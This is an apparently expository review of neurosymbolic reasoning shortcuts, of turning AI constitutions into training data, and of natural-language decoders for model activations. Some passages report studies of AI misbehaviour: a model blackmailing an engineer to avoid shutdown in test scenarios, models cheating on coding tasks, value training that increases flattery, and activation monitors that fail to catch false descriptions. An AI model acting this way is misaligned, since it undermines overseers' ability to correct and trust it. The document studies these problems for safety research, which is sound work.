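Suppose the email assistant has the rule "if a message is a legal notice, ask the user about it", and one network produces both "legal notice" (P) and "ask" (Q). For a particular message, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, so the rule's truth value is 0.55. Its slope is q − 1 = −0.9 for p and p = 0.5 for q, so training that increases the truth value at first lowers p 1.8 times as fast as it raises q. If each step changes p and q by 0.1 times their slopes, p reaches zero after seven steps, when q is still only 0.28. The rule is then completely true, but only because the assistant no longer recognizes the message as a legal notice. The slope for q is also zero, so the rule no longer trains the network to ask.

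The imbalance is often greater in a real network. Networks usually compute a probability by applying an S-shaped function to an underlying score, which multiplies the slopes by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). In this example, the slopes become −0.225 and 0.045, a ratio of five to one in magnitude.

Lowering p is sometimes the right correction, such as when the message is really a birthday greeting. The starting values of p and q also matter, because q rises faster than p falls when p + q is greater than 1. If the network has already learned from labelled examples to recognize legal notices with confidence, training on the rule will mostly teach it to ask.

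Other versions of "if P then Q" divide the correction differently. Van Krieken and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compare several, which give these results at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1:

| Version | Truth value of "if P then Q" | Result | Slope for p | Slope for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − p + pq | 0.55 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Kleene–Dienes | The larger of 1 − p and q | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
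| Łukasiewicz | 1 − p + q, but at most 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| Goguen | q/p, but at most 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Gödel | q if p > q, otherwise 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The Gödel version never lowers p, so it can't make the network stop recognizing legal notices. But if the network has mistaken a birthday greeting for a legal notice, this version trains it to ask about the greeting. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken et al., 2020) points out another weakness of the last three versions, which is that their slopes are zero whenever p is no greater than q. This covers at least half of all combinations of p and q. A network that gives both symbols 0.5 fully satisfies the rule without deciding whether the message is a legal notice.

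*Semantic loss* uses probability instead of fuzzy truth. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations of truth values that satisfy the rule, then takes the negative logarithm. The rule "if P then Q" forbids only P without Q. If the network treats the symbols as independent, that combination has probability p(1 − q), and the rest add up to 1 − p + pq, which is again the Reichenbach formula. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the logarithm divides both slopes by 0.55, so the loss still pushes p down 1.8 times as strongly as it pushes q up.

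Semantic loss has the advantage that logically equivalent rules always produce the same loss, whereas in fuzzy logic they may not. If fuzzy logic treats "and" as multiplication and P has a truth value of 0.5, "P and P" has a truth value of 0.25, although it means the same as P. The drawback of semantic loss is the amount of computation, since it sums over combinations of symbol values, and 20 yes-or-no symbols have over a million combinations. Marconato and colleagues note that software can often compress this sum, but not always.

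*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports a severe case of networks satisfying a rule without learning what it was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, but replaced all the labels for 6 with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network trained without the rule labelled 67% of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the rule's condition was often true. A network trained on the rule with semantic loss labelled none of them as nines, which satisfied the rule without the network recognizing a single 6. Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, recognized only 7.8% of the sixes.

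### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also use every symbol but give some of them the wrong meanings. In this case, called a *reasoning shortcut*, the system still makes correct decisions and obeys its rules. For example, if the driving network reports "red light" when it sees a pedestrian and "pedestrian" when it sees a red light, the car still stops whenever it should.

The mistake matters once another rule uses only one of the symbols. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network to an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

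| What is on the road | What the network reports | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision | Correct decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go** | **Stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The newsletter goal has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant deletes a message exactly when it is an old newsletter and the user has approved its deletion. A network that swaps "old newsletter" and "approved" deletes the same messages as a correct one. If the user later says, "Delete everything I've approved," an assistant using the swapped network will delete every old newsletter, including those the user wanted to keep.

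Better rules and data don't necessarily help. The stopping rule is correct, and the table covers every combination of pedestrians and red lights, yet the swapped network makes no errors as long as it drives the car. Its loss is exactly as low as that of the correct network, so more images of the same kind give training no reason to prefer either. Formally, let β(c) be the decision for a combination of real objects c, and let α(c) be the combination the network reports. A shortcut is any α that changes at least one combination but satisfies

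β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c in the training data.

There are many such shortcuts. Three of the four combinations in the table require the car to stop. If the network can respond to the image as a whole, then for each of these three, it could report any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 possible mappings, only one of which is correct. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations require it to stop, and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

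Shortcuts do no harm if people only ever need the original decisions. But they undermine explanations, because the car will report that it stopped for a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian. They also undermine formal verification, because software could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian". The concept of a pedestrian may well be a natural latent, the kind of variable that different models can share, but the training loss doesn't require the network to label it correctly.

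### When the rules fix the meanings

Some rules leave only one possible meaning for each symbol. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that learns digits from sums by applying the same network to each image separately. If two images of the same digit add up to 8, the network must classify both as 4. Training on such pairs for every digit fixes all ten meanings. A rule that only tests whether two binary digits differ doesn't fix them, because a network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right.

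In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the meanings of a network's outputs as fixed if exactly one assignment of labels to those outputs satisfies the rules. They mostly assume that each output gets a different label.

In one example, a network sorts images into four groups, A, B, C and D, which should be the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The clues are that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight assignments fit these clues, including one that swaps B and C. If a person says that A is 0, then D must be 3, but B and C could still be swapped until the person also labels one of them.

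Takemura and colleagues prove that if a puzzle has a unique solution, swapping any two labels must break a rule. But passing this test doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose three groups should be labelled 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each number is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks the rule, but moving every label one place gives 1, 2, 0, which is also valid. Knowing the correct label for one group is enough to rule out these rotations. Checking for symmetries isn't enough to establish uniqueness either, because a puzzle can have solutions that none of its general symmetries connect. Nobody has found a complete set of simple conditions that guarantees uniqueness.

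Deciding whether a solution is unique, with no shortcuts, is *coNP-complete*. A program can quickly confirm a given shortcut, but proving that none exist may require ruling out every alternative. Twenty outputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one assignments, and unless P = NP, every method needs a long search in some cases. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard, and finding the smallest set of extra labels that removes them is NP-hard.

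Searching for shortcuts can still be quick in practice. On eight benchmarks, a solver took about half a second or less to find all the alternatives or reach a limit of 10,000. With one-to-one labels, two of the eight had no shortcuts, while both driving benchmarks reached the limit. Takemura and colleagues built the driving puzzles from only a few invented examples, so the full training data might rule out some of these alternatives. To remove the shortcuts from one driving benchmark, their repair program had to fix the labels of all 21 outputs, so the rules no longer helped determine the meanings.

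Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that this analysis defines symmetry as if all symbols took their values from one shared list, which isn't true of four of the benchmarks. In one of them, two objects must match in colour, shape and material. Numbering the values of each attribute and putting them in a single list makes 91% of pairs of solutions seem unrelated by symmetry. If each attribute of each object can have its own relabelling, symmetries connect all the solutions. With the shared list, whether different shapes count as interchangeable also depends on their order in a configuration file, which has nothing to do with the rule.

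Xu also checked where trained networks take shortcuts. In digit-arithmetic tasks, all 94 cases in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong involved a product of zero. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the network can misread the other digit and still get the right answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the errors moved to 7. Twelve other target values also allowed consistent misreadings, but the networks never made them. Analyzing the rules can therefore show where shortcuts are possible, but not which ones training will produce.

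### Labels, prototypes and logic programs

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, but labelling only some of them may not be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested this on pairs of handwritten digits for which the training data gave only the sums, and only for some combinations of digits. It measured how well each system identified the digits by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed digits and false alarms. Even with every 4 and 9 in the training data labelled, three standard systems scored between 0.01 and 0.22. Adding a term that encouraged the networks to use all the digits raised two of the systems to 0.96 and 0.98, but the third, which used semantic loss, reached only 0.31.

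Their alternative used only one labelled image of each digit. The network turns every image into a point in space, and the point for a labelled image is that digit's *prototype*. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the more probable that digit is, with the probability proportional to e raised to minus the squared distance. With two prototypes at squared distances of 1 and 3, for example, the nearer one gets 88%. An update that makes the sums correct therefore also depends on what the image looks like. With prototypes, the three systems identified 95% to 98% of digits correctly, compared with 8% to 13% without them.

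A later test gave less consistent results. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, ran the semantic-loss version ten times and averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still fell into shortcuts. Their own version, which replaces the semantic loss with a stored list of valid digit combinations and favours those closest to the prototypes, averaged 96%. Two similar methods without prototypes stayed below 28%, so the labelled images accounted for most of the difference. However, the stored list must contain a representative sample of valid combinations, which may be hard to produce for complicated rules.

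Prototypes helped much less with real driving images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 symbols in each of 126 images, but the score for identifying symbols rose from 0.08 to only 0.16 and varied widely between runs. Pedestrians and traffic lights differ in size, position and lighting far more than handwritten digits do, so a few examples may not represent them well. The method doesn't need a labelled example of every symbol, as long as at least two symbols in each set of alternatives, such as the colours, have one. It places the missing prototypes at random around the average of the known ones, which makes it less accurate. In a task with coloured shapes, leaving one symbol without a labelled example lowered one system's score from 0.94 to 0.65, still well above the 0.25 it scored without prototypes.

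Takemura and Inoue change the reasoner instead. Their *differentiable logic programming* method stores the rules in a matrix, with a row for each rule and a column for each statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". To calculate how far a rule's conditions hold together, the method adds their truth values and subtracts one less than the number of conditions, with a minimum of zero. Two conditions with truth values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Each network output corresponds to one statement, so when a rule is broken, the method corrects the particular outputs that broke it.

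In the experiment with the missing sixes, this method recognized 92.3% of them in the first collection of digits and 42.4% in a second collection, taken from postal addresses. When the missing digit was 9, it recognized 65.6% and 19.4%, respectively. Takemura and Inoue attribute the improvement partly to the direct link between outputs and statements, but acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation. NeurASP, another system with that link, recognized none of the sixes, while DeepStochLog, which works differently, recognized 97.7%.

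They also tested how extra rules help, starting with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These allow a network to read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity, because it fixes the meaning of 2, and the other sums then fix 3 and 4. Accuracy on the five digits was as follows:

| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
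|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Differentiable logic programming | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

The fifth sum leaves only one correct solution, but most of the methods didn't find it. A proof that the rules fix every meaning applies to a network that obeys them perfectly, and training may stop well short of that. The extra sums are logically redundant, but they helped differentiable logic programming reach the right answer.

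A system should be uncertain about a symbol's meaning when neither the rules nor the labels can settle it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that many systems are confident instead because they give each symbol an independent probability. Suppose a training image shows a pedestrian, and the network can't tell whether to call this "pedestrian" or "red light". It should give each reading a probability of 0.5 and "neither" a probability of 0. But two independent probabilities of 0.5 give "neither" a probability of 0.25, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.75. Training can remove this error by making the network commit to either name, even though it has no evidence for choosing between them.

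One remedy is to train several networks to give different outputs wherever the rules allow it. Another is to have a network assign probabilities to whole combinations of symbols. Both methods can show where a label would help, though neither identifies the right meaning. In the driving example, labeling an image of a pedestrian with no traffic light in view would rule out the swap.

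## From written principles to model weights

Developers of language models also start from written rules, but usually no separate reasoner applies them, so training has to build the rules into the network's weights. Anthropic, for example, describes at length the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and says there that the document plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Training adjusts weights to fit examples, so a person or, more usually, another language model first has to turn the principles into examples.

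### Turning principles into examples

Suppose the email assistant's specification contains the principle "Ask before doing anything the user can't undo." A developer could write *documents*, such as news articles or stories about an assistant that asks before erasing a folder. They could also write *demonstrations*, which pair a user's request with a good reply, or produce *graded comparisons*, which label one of two replies as better.

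Training on documents and demonstrations makes their text more probable, using the same logarithmic loss as the driving network. Training on comparisons makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Neither calculation includes the principle itself. If every example involves deleting messages, "ask before deleting" fits the data as well as the intended principle does, and the assistant may send an embarrassing email without asking.

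Some principles never become examples. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, began with 211 requirements from Anthropic's constitution. An automatic filter kept 106, and manual checks and removing near-duplicates left 66. The filter rejected requirements about how to weigh priorities against each other, and those that couldn't be tested in a single exchange. It also rejected requirements for which a model would refuse to write a violation, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. These exclusions suited a research project, but a developer using the same filter would lose the rules for resolving conflicts and some of the most serious prohibitions.

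The conversion can also add content. The constitution contains many values, but to generate demonstrations of one of them, Liu and colleagues gave a model a specification that made that value its highest priority, above the user's requests. They did this to isolate the value's effects.

Demonstrations can also show the right action but omit the reason for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

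A second set of examples showed the assistant advising users who faced dilemmas of their own. A model drafted each reply, reread it alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. The full procedure reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. Training on the first drafts evidently put little of the constitution into the weights, even though the drafts were written under instructions to follow it.

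### What the document leaves open

Whoever writes the examples has to decide every case in them, including those the specification doesn't settle. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by looking for disagreement between models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

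Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. For example, if three of five models wrote the cloud paragraph and scored 5 for doing the task as asked, while two refused and scored 1, the standard deviation would be about 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

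They then had three language models judge five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. A response failed if most of the judges considered it a violation or couldn't tell. All five responses failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different responses all fail, there may be no response that would pass. In one such scenario, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering conflicted with the safety rules.

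Other scenarios revealed omissions in the Model Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, but the judges passed every response because the spec gave no basis for preferring the helpful ones.

Disagreement between models is a useful warning that the specification may be at fault, but a hard question could also cause both disagreement and mistakes. A more direct test would be to correct the text, retrain the models and see whether they disagree less. Models can also agree for reasons other than a clear specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The study used a version from April 2025, which OpenAI has since revised.

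The judges also interpreted the text differently. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a home-school science curriculum left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge passed it because it contained no false statements, while another failed it as inaccurate because of the omissions. Developers use similar models to grade training examples, so a grader's interpretation of "accurate" can end up in the weights without anyone choosing it. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a developer's models should satisfy its specification when judged by its own models. That would catch some failures, but not a misreading that the model and the judge share.

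### Training one value and measuring the others

A clear principle can still have side effects. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on 49 of their values, one value per copy, and measured how each copy's adherence to all 66 values changed. The results form a *generalization matrix* G, with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one. Let a be the original model's average score for a tested value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ the score after training on v₁. Then

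G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same,

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap to 1, so G = 0.5. If the value instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it loses half its starting value, so G = −0.5.

Liu and colleagues did this for four models, each trained once on demonstrations and once on comparisons. On average, training on a value closed between 26% and 42% of the gap for that value, but it also changed other values. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on comparisons, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 in absolute size on the rest. The worst effect was −0.79, which would lower a score of 0.6 to about 0.13.

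Part of this effect comes from the test itself, because each scenario sets two values against each other and favouring one means neglecting the other. But the trained value is the opposing one in only about one in 60 of any other value's scenarios, so most of the effect must have another source. One likely source is that all the values share the same weights. A reply that a grader prefers for its honesty may also be longer, blunter or less warm than the alternative, and training reinforces those differences too. One of the 66 values is to raise concerns and ask necessary questions before starting a task, and another is to avoid unnecessary questions about clear requests. If a developer trained the email assistant only on the first, it would see no examples that taught it when to stop asking.

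The wording of two values barely predicts how they will interact. The similarity of their written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the entries in the matrix. Comparing the network's internal activity when it applied each value raised this to 0.45, which still leaves much of the pattern unexplained. The pattern was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the matrices for different models and training methods. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, likewise found that training on one value can bring out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values they tried also made models more inclined to validate and flatter the user.

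### Training on documents about AI behaviour

Language models first learn from huge amounts of internet text, a stage called *pretraining*. Much of what that text says about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from this how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In one version, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about AI systems that faced a temptation and chose well.

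Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Each question had been the starting point for about 2,800 of those documents, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook that the documents didn't cover. After further training on demonstrations and comparisons, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with the added documents.

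OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used documents from the same collection and got much weaker results. It compares three versions of a model: one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, one on documents about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the first two scored about the same. On tests where the model acted as an agent, no two versions differed significantly on average.

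| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens (word fragments), throughout training | About 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Later training | Demonstrations and comparisons, some about safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, none about safety |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus conversations and agent tasks |

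The amount and timing of the documents probably don't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues found that adding only 500 million tokens of documents at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well, after later training, as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%). The choice of tests matters more. On the questions both studies used, the effect went in the same direction, and OpenAI's null results come mainly from tests that Tice and colleagues' small models couldn't have attempted. OpenAI's model also started with much better scores on the shared questions, which left less room for improvement. Reinforcement learning also seems to have weakened the effect. OpenAI tracked scores during this stage and reports that the harm done by the documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear. On the conversation and agent tests, the amount of reinforcement learning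 mattered more than which documents the model was trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution did survive reinforcement learning. But they used different documents, and their reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents by training it to avoid harm, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

### The principle or the tested behaviour

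A vague principle has no single correct set of permitted behaviours, so the definitions of sound and complete don't apply directly. "Ask before doing anything important" clearly covers erasing the mailbox and clearly doesn't cover marking a message as read, but reasonable people would disagree about unsubscribing from a mailing list. A workable standard is for the assistant to get the clear cases right and treat the others as unclear, for instance by asking the user. If it always unsubscribes without asking, it has adopted a reading that its developer never chose, even though no test could show that the behaviour is wrong.

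Even when principles are clear, a good test score may show only that a model has learned the tested behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations much like those in their test improved its test score but not its results in a broader automated audit. Such training makes the test less useful for detecting misalignment elsewhere.

A better test uses situations where the principle and a rival explanation imply different actions. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built one around a fictional shipping business. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents, many describing dispatchers who follow a charter even when it costs money. They then gave it 8,192 demonstrations in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When tested on cases where the charter and profit favored different ships,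 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the demonstrations with ones that put profit above the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the two models' answers supported the charter about equally.

This result makes sense because those 164 demonstrations were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. But it means that a few careless examples can outweigh very many documents, and that asking the model about its principles wouldn't reveal the change. The documents also had a limited effect on their own. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter.

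Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks often start to misbehave in other ways, but this doesn't happen if their prompts during training say that the cheating is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether teaching a model to believe the same message would also prevent it. They put the message into about 56,000 documents and trained a model on them before it learned to cheat. The model passed every test of belief, defending the message under direct questioning and in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had never seen the documents. The belief didn't have the effect on later learning that the same words had in a prompt.

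Graded conversations have given more encouraging results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than one given the same amount of training without these conversations. Rewarding the traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating in other areas. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or harmful training. A habit limited to the training examples wouldn't have spread this far, but the results can't show whether the model learned the principles as their writers meant them.

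Asking a model what it thinks may not show whether it has adopted the written principles. After training on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

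## From a model's internal state back to words

Training puts a goal into a network's weights. To find out which goal the network acquired, an observer has to translate from the network back into words. The observer can ask the model to explain itself, or train a separate *decoder* to describe the numbers inside the network. A self-explanation is another output of the model, so training may affect it in the same ways it affects the model's other answers. A decoder doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it is usually another language model and can make its own mistakes.

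### What self-explanations predict

An accurate explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its choices. Five predictor models then guessed its answer about another patient whose profile differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

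If accuracy is a₀ without explanations and a₁ with them, the normalized gain is (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀). A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, removes 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model.

Most of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but another capable model's reasoning could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

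Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they removed 6% of the errors, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

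These results are about the criteria a model applies to a decision, but a goal covers more than that. Two goals can lead to the same decision in every similar case and to different decisions elsewhere. The email assistant might truthfully explain that it deleted a message because the user approved the deletion, and that explanation would predict its behaviour on similar messages. It could still be pursuing good ratings from the user, and the difference would appear only when the user stopped rating it. The models in this study also had no clear reason to hide their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to models that do.

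### Scoring a description by reconstruction

Decoders read *activations*. At each layer, a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers for every token of text, and this list is the activation for that token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study to translate activations into English and back:

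1. The *verbalizer* V receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* R reads only the description and estimates the activation.
3. The error is the squared distance between the estimate and h. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The objective is to minimize the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖². Anthropic's announcement explains that nobody has a correct description to compare with, so a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Researchers use the same round trip to check formulas, but here it starts from an activation.

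The reported score is 1 minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. The objective doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalize the verbalizer for moving far from that style. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

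A description can score well and still be wrong about the one fact that matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 for newsletters and 0 for other messages. The second is 1 if the user has approved deletion and −1 if not. The email assistant is handling an approved newsletter, so h = (10, 1). If the mean activation is (0, 0), guessing the mean gives a squared error of 10² + 1² = 101.

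| Description | Reconstruction | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved newsletter | (10, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| An unapproved newsletter | (10, −1) | 4 | 0.96 |
| An approved newsletter, which the assistant wants to delete to save disk space | (10, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| An unapproved tax return | (0, −1) | 104 | −0.03 |

The second description reverses the approval, but its score drops by only 0.04. The third adds an invented motive with no drop in score, because the reconstructor doesn't use the extra clause.

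In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in general terms. Reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to pick out an activation, but an explanation should also be right about what the activation does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little or not at all.

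They contrast this with *intervention*, in which researchers change the internal state and watch the output. In an earlier experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had misread the feature, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

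### How often false claims go unnoticed

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The reconstructor converted descriptions into activations, and the test compared how close each came to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where chance would give 50%. These edits increased the reconstruction's angle from the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

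The test assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but some of its claims were probably already false. In those cases the test compared two false claims, so the real ability to detect false claims may be somewhat better than 60.2%.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions written by a released autoencoder for the same model. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only 2.1% of the reversals lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter to the reconstruction is probably higher, because in a control where the activation did contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Simple decoders also recovered few specific facts from these activations, which suggests that the verbalizer often filled gaps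 with guesses.

In small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in all five standard runs. False wording carried information that only that reconstructor could use, and an independently trained reconstructor depended on the wording far less. Released autoencoders show little sign of such codes. When another model reworded Denamganaï's descriptions, the median shift in the reconstruction was only 2.1% of the distance to a different conversation's description.

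Training alone doesn't seem to remove false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy. They advise readers to trust general themes over details and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

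Other researchers have changed the training. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a decoder to reconstruct the original text from an activation, rewarding it for preserving the text's gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, this method invented a patient's name 10% of the time, against 87% to 99% for three earlier decoders. But it gave the right name only 3% of the time, so the improvement came from leaving names out. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

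Both methods correct claims that someone can check against the text, but they can't directly correct a claim about what the model is trying to achieve, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the network under study by adding outputs during training that have to predict chosen facts from its activations. This keeps those facts easy to read. A separate *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained this way, and 82% of the time in an ordinary version. When an adversary edited the descriptions to make them false while keeping a high reconstruction score, the figures were 95% and 51%. A developer could use this method for "approved", since the mail program records approvals. Using it for the assistant's goal would require examples in which the developer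 already knew the goal.

### Whether decoders add anything to the text

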